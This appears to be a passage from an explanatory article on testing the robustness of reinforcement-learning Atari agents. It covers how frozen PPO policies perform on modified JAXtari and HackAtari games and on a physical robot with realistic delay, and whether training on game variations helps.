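PPO agents were trained on 15 of the games, with three seeds and 10 million steps per run, and their frozen policies were tested on the changed versions. Performance fell for most combinations of game and change, and rarely improved. Swapping the pictures of objects without affecting play made agents fail in several games, as did making a game simpler. These results agree with the HackAtari study, but how to interpret a drop depends on the type of change.

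| Type of change | Example from JAXtari | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Freeway's cars become bicycles | The agent relied on how objects look |
| Simplification | The asteroids in Asteroids move more slowly | The agent relied on familiar timing or positions |
| Movement | The ball in Breakout drifts to the right | A shortcut, or a lack of practice at a new skill |
| Reward | Asteroids penalises shooting | The old behaviour doesn't suit the new goal |

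Reward changes are a poor test of a frozen policy. The agent no longer learns from reward, so even with a perfect understanding of the standard game, it can't find out that shooting now loses points. Some changes that seem to simplify a game have a similar problem. One removes all the other cars from Enduro, a race in which the player scores by overtaking, so presumably nobody could score. Before blaming an agent for a low score, a tester should check that a person or a specially trained agent can do well in the changed version.

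Two choices in the experiment may have exaggerated the drops. The games had no sticky actions, so an agent could partly memorise its play, and almost any change to the movement of objects would disrupt a memorised routine. The runs were also only about a fifth of the traditional length. However, the summary figures are again interquartile means, which leave out the largest drops. The worst cases can be found in the results for each game and change.

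### What the extra speed makes affordable

JAXtari completed 100 million training steps from pixels in 32 minutes on average by running 2,048 copies of a game at once on one graphics card. Showing with 95% confidence that training on one game fails less than 5% of the time requires 59 runs without a failure, which would take about 31 hours at that rate. Most researchers could not do 59 runs of the traditional length on the original emulator.

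Testing frozen policies takes even less computing time. All the tests on changed games took two hours of graphics-card time, so a tester could run far more than the 30 episodes per version used here. But the highest training speeds require thousands of parallel copies of the game, and the main experiments used eight. PPO may learn differently with thousands of copies, so a tester should check this before treating the fast runs as equivalent to runs with eight.

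The rewritten games can differ from the originals in timing, collisions and rare events, and they lack the difficulty switches. Delfosse and colleagues checked the rules against the manuals with the help of language models, had people play the two versions side by side, and found that PPO's learning curves were broadly similar in both.

However, they warn that a policy trained on the original emulator can't be used directly in JAXtari, because small differences in implementation are enough to break it. Testing an existing ALE agent therefore requires HackAtari or a similar tool, and results from JAXtari apply to agents trained there. This failure is also an example of the weakness these tests are meant to detect, since the two versions look and play almost alike.

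### A robot at the joystick

*Physical Atari* changes the equipment instead of the game. A camera films a small screen, a computer chooses an action, and three motors move a real joystick and press its button. The game keeps running while this happens. Not counting the time the network takes to choose an action, the joystick reaches its position about 165 milliseconds after a picture appears on the screen, which is close to a human reaction time.

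At 60 frames a second, the delay is about ten frames. Sticky actions almost never delay an action that long, so they can't replace a test with realistic delay.

The researchers trained agents directly on the robot in six games. The agents, which learn action values, made progress in all six. After six hours of training, the researchers tested each policy on the robot it was trained on and on a second robot of the same design. Every policy did worse on the second robot, especially in games that need precise timing. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball.

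This experiment shows that a small change can hurt performance, but it doesn't measure the effect of delay itself, because the agents had trained with a similar delay. *At Human Speed* (2018) measured that effect by training IMPALA on six games with delays of up to 333 milliseconds and telling the agent which actions had yet to take effect. Longer delays led to significantly lower scores in every game except Ms. Pac-Man, where the results were mixed.

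The effect of delay also depends on the algorithm. Keen Technologies, which built the robot, reports in its *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) that most older algorithms lose performance gradually as the delay grows, faster in Breakout than in Ms. Pac-Man. It says many newer ones fail because they learn to predict the result of each action as if actions took effect immediately. The notes give no scores, but a tester can easily check the claim by queueing each action for a few steps before sending it to the emulator.

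There is less evidence about sensor noise. The slides for the same talk, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, report that image-processing networks tolerate a wide range of camera distortions, but that it was not yet clear how well they work under different lighting. The robot experiments fixed the camera's focus and exposure and smoothed successive pictures, so they reveal little about the effect of unexpected changes in the image.

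### Is it fair to fail the agent?

One view is that these tests mostly reveal gaps in the training data, so an agent shouldn't be faulted for failing them. In standard Pong, an agent gets the same reward whether it relies on the ball or the opponent's paddle, so it has no reason to prefer the ball. People, by contrast, bring decades of experience with moving objects, and they can recognise a boxer even when it is red. Keen Technologies compares an agent learning its first game to a newborn baby that opens its eyes and starts to play.

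The opposing view is that real use brings changes that nobody planned. Lighting varies, parts wear out, and even two robots of the same design behave differently. Someone who relies on the agent needs to know whether it will still work after such changes, even if a failure would be understandable. Delfosse and colleagues add that a high score on the standard game encourages people to assume the agent has understood the game.

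Both views are reasonable, but only the second matters for a claim about reliability in use. The first is a good reason to look for a remedy in the training data and not to call an agent unintelligent because it fails, but it doesn't make the agent any safer to use. A method needs to pass these tests if a paper suggests that its results carry over to cars or robots, but not if the paper claims only that the method steadies returns in the standard game.

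### Training on variations

The obvious remedy is to train on changed versions of the games. In Pong, a trainer could switch on the lazy enemy in half of the episodes. Copying the opponent would then lose points in those episodes, so the agent would earn more reward by following the ball, which works in all of them. Varying the colours instead would not help, because the opponent would still follow the ball. The trainer has to vary the coincidence that the agent exploits, and so usually has to discover the shortcut first.

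There is little evidence from Atari that varying the games during training works. Delfosse and colleagues point out in *JAXtari* that their games make it easy to vary colours and rules at random during training, but they did not test the idea. On the robot, letting the agents continue to learn after the switch to a new body improved their performance in both games tried. This is encouraging, but it requires an agent that can keep learning safely while in use. Practice also can't remove every difficulty, since agents trained with long delays still scored lower.

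Delfosse and colleagues warn that agents may also overfit to HackAtari's changes as the toolkit becomes popular. They cite earlier work in which agents trained on a wide range of generated levels still learned the wrong goal.

A tester should therefore keep some changes out of training, including at least one of a different type from those used in training. For instance, an agent could train on Freeway with random car colours and speeds, then play with new colours and with all the cars stopped. Good scores with the new colours would show only that the agent had learned to ignore colour. Stopping the cars would test whether the benefit extends to a new kind of change.
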